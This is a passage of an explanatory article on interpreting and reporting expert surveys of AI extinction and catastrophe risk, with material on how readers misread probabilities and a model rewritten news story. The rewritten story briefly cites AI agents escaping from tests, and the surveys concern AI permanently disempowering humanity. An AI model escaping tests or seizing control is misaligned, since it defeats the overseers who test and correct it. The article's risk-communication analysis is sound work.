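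In October 2025 another large survey appeared to contradict this one. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4 percent of 3,718 answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse and misinformation.

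Both results can be true because the questions measure different things. A researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. If every researcher held that view, the median estimate of extinction would be 5 percent and none would name extinction as their chief worry. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern within their own survey, where 86 percent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

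The question format matters here too. Grace and colleagues named extinction and asked people for a number, while the London team let its respondents write whatever came to mind. The London team then sorted the answers by hand, counting "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately. Adding both would raise the share with this general kind of worry to about 8 percent at most. Karanam's article does not give a response rate.

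The rest of Karanam's title, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far. The answers show that few researchers rank extinction first, but they don't show how many are concerned about it.

### The newest surveys and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel for separate estimates under slow and rapid AI progress, which is more informative than a single median. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. The table gives the experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that involves AI and kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

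| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A reporter who quoted only the 10 percent would leave out the condition that makes it five times the lower figure. These numbers also can't be ranked against the 5 percent from 2023, because the outcomes differ. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction, and people could permanently lose control of their future without that many deaths.

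Another panel produced much higher figures in June 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a Delphi study, in which participants usually see the group's answers and can then revise their own. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least 10 percent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers helped run the study, explained that "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

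Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by putting the odds at one in five that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do enough damage to kill millions of people. Readers would naturally think of deaths, but the study's definition was very broad and also included a large enough financial loss.

The two panels are also hard to reconcile. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied a chance of only about 16 percent by 2031 for an event that met the same $100 billion threshold or killed just 50 people. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the 24 risks overlap and the larger study also counted political collapse. Still, a reporter who cites one panel should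 mention the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper behind the larger study, also reports that with practical safeguards only five risks stayed above 10 percent, though all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the question. Before a public event at Harvard on AI extinction, the audience answered almost the same question as Grace's respondents, and their answers averaged 50.5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People who attend such an event are likely to be unusually worried already.

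In November 2026, Kauk put Grace's question to 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and reported the results in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. The models' agreement adds almost no evidence about the risk, because they learned from much of the same human writing. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

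### Objections to "low" and to any number

Many researchers would not call the danger from AI "low probability." Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of Grace's respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. For an asteroid, a 1 percent chance of impact is enough to trigger a notice to the United Nations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a figure of 20 percent for a catastrophic outcome from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and a range of 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

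Others think the chance is tiny. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that people define "doom" differently, so some of the spread may come from differing definitions. Even so, the disagreement is too wide for either "unlikely" or "likely" to be neutral.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects every estimate on the grounds that extinction by AI is too unlike past events. Grace and colleagues concede part of this, writing that their respondents' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth" and that experts have often forecast badly even in their own subjects.

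People who defend publishing researchers' probability estimates usually argue that governments have to decide what to do despite the uncertainty, and that a vague word such as "serious" hides disagreement that a number would reveal. This is a good reason to publish the numbers, but they are still opinions rather than measurements. A reporter can treat them as an opinion poll and say how many people answered, what they answered and how far apart they were. If half the researchers who answered said 5 percent or more, the reporter can say so, but the survey cannot establish that there is a 5 percent chance of extinction.

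### How people read percentages, ranges and words

Even an accurate number can give the wrong impression. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41 percent refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21 percent refused when they read that such patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so. The figures are equivalent, but the first may have made clinicians picture 20 violent patients.

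People can also focus on a large number and overlook the total it is out of. In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi found that people rated a cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice as high. A story that compares two risks should therefore use the same total for both, such as "5 in 1,000" and "30 in 1,000".

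Readers may also be unsure what a percentage refers to when it describes a one-off event. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what "a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Many thought it would rain in 30 percent of the area or for 30 percent of the time. Forecasters meant that it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they make such a forecast. A "5 percent chance" of an AI catastrophe is even harder to interpret, because there is no series of similar cases. Some readers may take it to mean that 5 percent of people would die or that 5 percent of experts are worried.

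Readers also misunderstand probabilities expressed in words. The UN's climate panel uses "very unlikely" for a chance below 10 percent and "very likely" for one above 90 percent. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that readers took such phrases to mean something much closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the range appeared beside the phrase. "Very unlikely (less than 10 percent)" is therefore better than "very unlikely" alone, but it still covers both a 3 percent chance of an asteroid impact and a one-in-a-billion chance of a collider catastrophe.

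Giving a range may reduce readers' trust in a story less than editors might fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read about figures such as unemployment or migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw a numerical range understood that the figure was less certain, but trusted the number and its source only slightly less, if at all. A general statement in words that the true figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more.

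This is good evidence for printing a range when official statisticians have measured something imperfectly. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the ranges in those experiments were fairly narrow and concerned facts about the world at the time. Readers who see an AI range of 0 to 70 percent might reasonably conclude that the experts know very little. An editor who left out the range to keep readers' trust would be encouraging them to trust the number too much.

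### A rewritten story

BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* announced under its headline that, according to more than 1,500 AI researchers, there is "a 5 percent chance" that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. The figure came from Grace and colleagues. But the sentence turns a median into a shared opinion, leaves out the possibility of permanent disempowerment, and gives no hint of how far apart the answers were. The full headline also spoke of a survey that "sets the chances" of extinction, which no survey can do. A version for December 2026 might read:

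> **AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of human extinction**
>
> In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Half of them put it at 5 percent or more. Their answers were personal judgements and ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Only 15 percent of the researchers invited took part. In 2026 a separate panel of experts considered a lesser disaster, in which AI helps kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2 percent if AI improves slowly and 10 percent if it improves rapidly. Evidence that developers can reliably control more capable systems would be a reason to lower these estimates, and more cases of AI agents escaping from tests would be a reason to raise them.

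The new opening is about four times as long as the original, and many editors would want to cut it. The 2026 panel could move to the second paragraph. For a phone alert, one sentence would be enough: "In a 2023 survey, half of AI researchers who answered saw at least a 5% risk of extinction or permanent loss of human power; others said zero."
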